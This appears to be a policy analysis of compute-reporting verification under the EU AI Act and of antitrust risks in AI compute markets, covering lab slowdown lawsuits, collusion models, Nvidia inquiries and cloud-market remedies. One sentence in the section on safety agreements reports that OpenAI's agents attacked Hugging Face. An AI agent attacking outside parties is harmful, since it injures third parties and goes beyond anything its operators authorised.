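One shared billing system could explain several of these patterns, so an investigator can't simply multiply their probabilities. Matching mistakes are stronger evidence than matching totals, because two firms may both correctly record 7,012,400 GPU-hours but are unlikely to omit the same two days independently.

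Investigators should look closely at corrections made after an inquiry. Suppose that in May the AI Office asks a cloud about a run, and in June the cloud lowers its January figure from 8.6 million GPU-hours to 7.0 million, the number the developer declared. The investigator should find out who requested the change and whether other customers' bills changed too. If metered electricity use on the cluster implies 8.6 million GPU-hours with a standard error of 5%, the revised figure is 3.7 standard errors below the metered estimate. With a rougher electricity estimate, whose standard error is 20%, the gap would be less than one standard error, too small to show which figure is right.

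### Making a false report harder to arrange

Developers and cloud providers should file separately, on the same day, without seeing each other's figures. They could still collude, but they would have to agree on every monthly entry in advance and keep their accounts consistent afterwards. Monthly hashes of the logs would expose later edits. The regulator could also vary the questions, asking the cloud provider for the busiest week in March and the developer for the number of chips in use on a particular night.

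Random re-measurement would make collusion risky even for a perfectly coordinated pair. Heim and colleagues reviewed the American executive order and the proposed AI Act in 2024 and found that neither had developed practical means for robust spot checks. The AI Office still has no clear power to conduct spot checks at a cloud provider.

Existing leniency programmes were designed for cartels, and a cloud that helped one customer file a false figure might not qualify. The AI Act has no leniency programme of its own. A regulator could offer immunity to the cloud or the developer, whichever reports a false declaration first, provided it hands over the original records. Each firm would then be less able to trust the other to stay silent. This would work best for a cloud with many customers, which has more to protect than one deal, and badly for a cloud that depends on a single developer.

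Employees don't share all their employer's incentives. Falsifying a large cloud's records would probably involve staff in billing, operations and sales. If 20 people knew and each had an independent 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 46%. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act, but the EU doesn't pay them. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, which could encourage employees to report if a listed developer also misled its investors.

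### Sharing data without helping a cartel

If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among three clouds, each would see only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The clouds could detect the split by comparing customers, but they would also learn about one another's sales. Heim and colleagues expect oversight of clouds to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only the few providers able to host such large workloads. But with so few providers, leaked data would be more useful to a cartel.

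The regulator should therefore collect the clouds' reports separately and do the matching itself. It should also be careful about what it sends back, because even telling a cloud that a customer has crossed the threshold reveals that the customer is buying elsewhere.

Cloud providers face less antitrust risk under a legal duty to report than under a voluntary scheme. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that the ban on anticompetitive agreements doesn't apply when national law leaves firms no room to act independently. Official encouragement doesn't give the same protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the US Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that government officials had known of their buying programme and gone along with it.

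American agencies already make a similar distinction for cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement treats sharing technical threat data, such as attack signatures, as unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Such data does not include information about prices, output, customers or plans. Cloud providers could probably share methods for recognising disguised training on the same basis, but sharing a list of customers suspected of disguising it would be much riskier.

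### Safety agreements between laboratories

Developers face the same problem when they discuss safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation even where the fear is unfounded. The proposed cooperation ranges from sharing incident reports and pooling compute for safety tests to a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing incident reports is fairly easy to defend, but a joint pause is harder because it directly limits what competitors produce.

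On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four in a California federal court on behalf of a proposed national class.

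The plaintiffs argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, paying customers get less. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

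The companies can reasonably argue that there was no agreement. Public support for an essay isn't necessarily a commitment to do anything, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't itself limit output. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government to mediate such talks or issue a narrow waiver for them, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption to begin. OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, two months before the essay.

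If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' agreement not to bid against one another on price. The companies could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees, while a short pause to fix a dangerous model might give customers a better product. A court would have to decide whether to weigh that benefit or condemn the agreement outright as a limit on output.

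Damages could be large. As an invented example, suppose ten million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a court found that an illegal agreement had made the service worth 5% less for six months. Their losses would be $60 million, which American law would triple to $180 million. However, it would be very hard to prove how good the chatbot would have been without a slowdown.

The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has denied the request to separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether there was an agreement.

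AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller sees less need for an exemption, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

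A laboratory can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq reports that the department's antitrust chief has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A favourable reply wouldn't stop customers from suing. Laboratories can also register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages, though Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial.

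Refusing to cooperate also has risks. In November, nonprofit groups sued the same four companies and Meta under California's law against unfair business practices to stop them developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers.

A slowdown agreement that set a maximum amount of training compute would further expose the companies to antitrust risk. Rivals would be agreeing to an explicit limit, and each would want to check the others' chip-hours for compliance. Those checks would produce the same records of quotas and monthly output that investigators look for in an ordinary cartel. If a government set the limit by law and collected each company's figures separately, the companies could comply without agreeing on anything or seeing one another's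 data.

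## What is lost when there are only a few suppliers

Rivals can keep prices high through tacit collusion, even without seeing one another's data. Tacit collusion is lawful and gets easier as the number of sellers falls. Having few sellers also weakens the statistical tests that might distinguish tacit collusion from a cartel.

### When high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product every period, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If every firm charges the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of Π per period and each gets Π ÷ n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of Π for one period. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit in any later period.

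Let δ be the weight a firm gives to profit one period later. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the price high is then worth:

(Π ÷ n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π ÷ (n × (1 − δ))

Undercutting is worth Π. Keeping the price high pays at least as well if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum weight is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

A period here is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, three firms would meet the condition even if rivals took four years to respond, and ten firms would meet it if rivals took up to 13 months. Impatience alone would therefore rarely stop three firms from keeping prices high.

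Collusion is harder to sustain when firms are unequal. A firm with a share s of the profit must give future profit a weight of at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm has the most to gain from undercutting. In high-bandwidth memory, the smallest of the three makers had 17% of shipments in mid-2025. It would need a weight of 0.83, about the same as a firm in a market of six equal firms.

When the condition holds, high prices can last, but the same firms could also keep prices at cost indefinitely, because no firm gains by raising its price alone. An investigator can therefore use the condition to choose which markets to watch, but not as evidence that firms have coordinated.

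### What helps and hinders coordination in compute

| Feature of the market | Effect on coordination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers, costly entry | Helps | Each seller keeps a larger share of the high profits |
| Published price indexes | Helps | Sellers notice falling prices sooner |
| Customers who rarely switch | Mostly helps | A price cut wins few existing customers, though sellers may still fight over new ones |
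| Secret contracts | Hinders | Rivals can't see discounts |
| Large, infrequent orders | Hinders | One order may be worth a price war |
| New chip generations | Hinders | Future profits are less certain |
| Buyers that design their own chips | Hinders | They can move work off the seller's chips |
| Sold-out capacity | Mixed | A seller can't take rivals' customers, and can't punish a rival either |

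George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that secret price cuts are the main threat to collusion. Edward Green and Robert Porter extended the idea in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms can't tell whether a fall in the market price comes from cheating or from weak demand, so they sometimes start price wars even when nobody has cheated. Similarly, a cloud provider that loses a large developer may not know whether a rival undercut it or the developer changed its plans.

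The pricing condition can be adapted for large orders. Suppose an order is worth K periods of the whole market's normal profit, and a firm can win all of it by undercutting. The firm will hold its price if:

K × (n − 1) ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ)

With a monthly weight of 0.99, the right-hand side is 99. Three firms could then resist undercutting each other for an order worth up to about 49 months of normal profit, and ten firms for one worth up to 11 months. Orders in this market can be very large. Anthropic, for example, has committed more than $100 billion each to Amazon and Google.

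New chip generations make future profits from collusion less certain, so firms give them less weight. If contracts prevent rivals from winning back customers for two years, a 10% interest rate gives later profits a weight of 0.83. If there is also only a 70% chance that the high prices will survive the next generation, the weight falls to 0.58, which is too low to sustain collusion among three equal firms but enough for two.

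Google and Amazon can respond to a higher Nvidia price by using more of their own chips. This protects smaller developers only if the two companies also rent those chips out at competitive prices. They might prefer to let their rental prices rise with Nvidia's.

### Why tests lose power

Suppose three cloud providers raise their prices during a shortage, and an economist wants to know whether coordination added 10%. The economist predicts each price change from costs and demand. Assume that these predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The errors of any two providers have a correlation of 0.8, because the shortage affects all of them. The average error for the three then has a standard deviation of:

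15 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3) ≈ 14 percentage points

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the economist would detect the extra 10% only 18% of the time. Coordination would have to add about 35% to be detected 80% of the time.

Thirty providers would be no better if all of them were under suspicion, because the economist needs some that faced the same shortage but had no part in the suspected coordination. Subtracting the average error of these uninvolved providers from that of the suspects cancels the error they share and leaves each provider's own error, about 6.7 points.

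| Providers compared | Standard error, percentage points | Chance of detecting an extra 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 suspects, no comparison group | 14.0 | 18% |
| 30 suspects, no comparison group | 13.5 | 18% |
| 3 suspects, 3 others | 5.5 | 57% |
| 3 suspects, 10 others | 4.4 | 73% |

In a market with only three sellers, all of them suspects, the last two rows are unavailable. Collecting prices for longer adds little if errors are strongly correlated from month to month. With a correlation of 0.9 between one month's error and the next, 24 monthly prices carry about as much information as two independent ones. If only one of the three sellers is a suspect, it will show the largest unexplained price increase by chance one time in three.

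Collusion further up the supply chain may be invisible in rental prices. Suppose memory makes up 10% of the cost of a server, and servers make up half the cost of renting out a GPU. A cartel that raised memory prices by 20% would add only 1% to the rental cost. An investigator would have to examine memory contracts directly.

Having few suppliers also makes compute declarations harder to check. A regulator that doubts a cloud provider's record of idle hours would normally compare it with other providers' records. If there are only three providers, that leaves two for comparison, and either may own part of the developer whose declaration is being checked.

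### Collusion, single-firm power and vertical deals

One powerful firm can cause high prices without help from its rivals. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolising a market, and Article 102 TFEU prohibits abusing a dominant position. American law doesn't prohibit a monopolist from simply charging a high price. EU law can treat an excessive price as an abuse, but such cases are rare.

A vertical deal is an agreement between firms at different stages of the supply chain, such as a chip maker and a cloud provider. It can help customers by financing new capacity, or harm them by shutting out rivals. American courts generally apply the rule of reason to such deals.

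Prices can also rise when separate firms have market power at successive stages of the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies charges more and sells less than one combined firm. Suppose customers would use 10 million GPU-hours if they were free, and 1 million fewer for every dollar added to the hourly price. The only cost is $2 an hour, which the chip maker pays. A single firm controlling both stages would charge $6 an hour and rent out 4 million hours. If a separate monopoly controlled each stage, the chip maker would charge the cloud provider $6 an hour, and the cloud provider would charge customers $8 and rent out 2 million hours. Customers would pay more than a perfect cartel of combined firms would charge, even though nobody had colluded.

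Comparing profits at each stage can help distinguish between the explanations. If Nvidia's market power is the main cause, most of the extra profit should go to Nvidia, while the cloud providers that buy its chips earn ordinary margins. If the providers are colluding, their margins after chip costs should rise. A shortage can raise margins at both stages, so this comparison works best once providers have spare capacity.

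### The inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department began examining Nvidia under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. In October 2026, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that officials were asking about the company's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. They had also explored whether Nvidia gave larger allocations of AI chips to customers that bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip company whose technology it had licensed. In a shortage, such a practice could give a cloud provider a strong reason to buy equipment it wouldn't otherwise want.

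In a separate inquiry, the department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid merger review, and has sent a formal demand for information, according to The Indian Express. Groq called the deal a non-exclusive licence, but its chief executive and chief operating officer both moved to Nvidia. In November, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Nvidia faced an antitrust investigation. Semafor didn't give the investigation's scope and said there was no indication then that the department would seek criminal charges against the company.

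These accounts concern Nvidia's own conduct and its deals with customers and other companies. None of them describes a price-fixing agreement among cloud providers.

Nvidia's financing of smaller GPU clouds could affect competition among them more directly. Mint's *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies* describes the AI Compute Partnership, which Nvidia announced in July 2026. Nvidia promised to rent any capacity that a cloud couldn't sell, making it easier for the cloud to borrow money for chips. Nvidia and the cloud would set a base hourly rate to cover the cloud's costs, and Nvidia would take half of any revenue above it. If the base rate was $2.00 and the cloud rented out a GPU for $3.00 an hour, Nvidia would get 50 cents.

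The programme could increase competition by helping clouds that lenders would otherwise turn away. But Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity could also set a minimum price. A cloud with idle chips might normally accept any price above its running costs, which are perhaps 20 cents an hour. If Nvidia would pay $2.00 for the same hour, the cloud would have no reason to accept less from anyone else. Every cloud with the same guarantee would have the same minimum, without any agreement among them. The guaranteed rates aren't public, so the size of this effect is unknown.

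A revenue share would also probably require Nvidia to see how much several competing clouds earn from each GPU. If Nvidia passed that information between them or used it to steer their prices, the separate vertical deals could become a hub-and-spoke case. Nvidia's billing data could also help an auditor check a cloud's records, though Nvidia would have a financial interest in both sets of figures.

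| Matter | On the public record | Reported by unnamed sources | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip allocation | – | Officials explored whether buying other Nvidia products earned customers more chips | Whether Nvidia did this |
| Groq deal | A licence, and executives who moved to Nvidia | The department demanded information and may seek a fine | Whether Nvidia evaded merger review |
| Financing for GPU clouds | $36 billion of commitments, typically for six years | A 50% revenue share, and rentals limited to approved customers | Whether the terms broke any law |
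| August pause | Nvidia says the business model is "still in place" | Nvidia paused some deals | The reason for any pause |

It is especially easy to read too much into the reported pause. Some Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny, and some clouds had objected to Nvidia choosing their customers, but Mint reports that the precise reason for the decision couldn't be learned. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports that the company denied the pause. CNA's *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies, WSJ reports* describes another pressure, investors' worries that Nvidia's money was inflating demand for its own chips. That month the company had also helped arrange $500 billion of financing for customers and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI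 data-centre lease.

### What authorities have found about cloud markets

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published a conclusion, which the American inquiries have not. In the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), the inquiry group found that competition in cloud services "is not working well". Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) gives the main reasons. New providers face high barriers to entry, and customers rarely switch, partly because of technical differences and fees for moving data out. Microsoft's licensing terms also make its software more expensive to use on rival clouds.

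These are problems of market structure and single-firm power. To address them, the group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set binding rules for their conduct.

In March 2026, the CMA's board chose a milder course than the group had recommended (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). AWS and Microsoft made voluntary commitments instead. According to Digital Policy Alert, they promised to waive data-transfer fees for at least 180 days for UK customers switching providers, lower the fees for using several clouds at once, and connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's.

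The board reviewed progress six months later. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that on 16 October the CMA said AWS and Microsoft could do more to address these barriers and left open a full investigation. On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, a proposal that covers the licensing problem. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

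The European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms called gatekeepers. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) cites their scale, customers' high switching costs, and AI tools and partnerships that have become decisive when customers choose a cloud. A third investigation is examining whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services.

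The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) reported that a decision was expected in November, but the Commission had not announced one by 30 November. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that day that officials were likely to designate both services within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply with duties on data portability, interoperability and favouring their own products. Easier switching would make it more profitable to undercut a rival. But none of the duties reported so far would give the AI Office a cloud provider's records of a customer's GPU-hours.

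Akimitsu argues that public attention falls on the wrong layers. In that study, cloud has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,410, compared with 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced chip packaging. The cloud figure depends heavily on how one defines the market. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* gives UK shares of about 40% each for AWS and Microsoft and 10% for Google, which would make the index at least 3,300.

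Akimitsu also claims that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. The claim is too strong for memory chips, since American and European authorities punished Korean manufacturers for the cartel of 1998 to 2002. It is more convincing for gallium, a metal used in some chips, because a single country produces almost all of it.

### Remedies that still work with three suppliers

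New suppliers would be the most direct remedy, but chip factories take years to build. A regulator can improve its evidence sooner.

| Remedy | Main cost | Usefulness with three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data from buyers | Staff time, protecting commercial secrets | High for actual prices and GPU-hours |
| Confidential contract register | New legal duty, secure system | High, if suppliers never see one another's entries |
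| Foreign or past markets as benchmarks | Low | Limited, because the same firms often sell in both |
| Regulator-owned meters | Equipment, access to sites, legal powers | High for capacity in use, none for prices |
| Auditors independent of suppliers | A levy, trained staff | High for reported compute, little for prices |

**Purchase data from buyers** are the best place to start. Developers already have the invoices, rejected offers and refusals that an investigator needs, and those that paid too much have a reason to hand them over. A developer hiding training compute has the opposite incentive, so the regulator should ask every large buyer and compare the answers with suppliers' records. These data won't solve the shared shortage problem. In the earlier example, removing every provider's individual error would still leave only an 18% chance of detecting the extra 10%. Rejected offers may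 be more revealing than average prices because they show whether a cloud provider with spare chips tried to win the customer.

**A confidential contract register** would collect the same facts routinely, before anyone could alter the records. Suppliers would report the price, length, chip type and number of GPU-hours for each large contract. With a threshold of 1 million GPU-hours, a developer would have to split a typical run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s into at least eight contracts to stay out of the register. The regulator could detect such splitting by adding up each customer's contracts.

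The register of GPU contracts must stay confidential. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They thought publication had probably made it easier for the firms to avoid competing. When firms compete repeatedly, publishing prices helps them notice a rival's discount sooner. Publishing prices from the register could have the same effect in a market with three sellers, even if it gave only averages.

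Foreign and past markets can provide the missing comparison group with little effort. But AWS, Microsoft and Google sell worldwide, so a cartel could also raise prices abroad. If it added 10% in the market under investigation and 6% elsewhere, the comparison would show a difference of only 4 points. With a standard error of 5.5 points, the chance of detecting the cartel would fall from 57% to 18%. Smaller GPU clouds have a similar weakness as a benchmark, because they can raise prices when the large firms do. Past prices avoid this problem if they predate any coordination, but they are often for older chips and from a time without a shortage.

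**Regulator-owned meters** don't depend on the number of suppliers or on whether they cooperate with one another. At about 1.4 kW per chip, 10,000 busy H100s would use 14 MW. If a cloud told customers that a cluster of that size was sold out while it drew 6 MW for weeks, the regulator would have good reason to ask about withheld supply. The cloud might answer that customers had reserved the chips and left them idle, which its contracts could confirm. The same readings would limit how much a cloud and a developer could together understate the compute used in a training run. The regulator also needs the right to enter the site and has to prevent tampering, which are harder than installing a meter, so it makes sense to begin with clusters large enough for a run near a compute threshold.

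**Separating audit from supply** is most useful for compute declarations. As in the Gujarat experiment, cloud providers should not choose or directly pay their auditors. An auditor with only three equally large clients could lose a third of its income by offending one. The regulator should also exclude anyone with a recent contract or a financial stake in either the cloud provider or the developer. Forcing cloud providers to sell their shares in developers would go further, but it would disrupt many billions of dollars in financing and leave developers with the same few suppliers.
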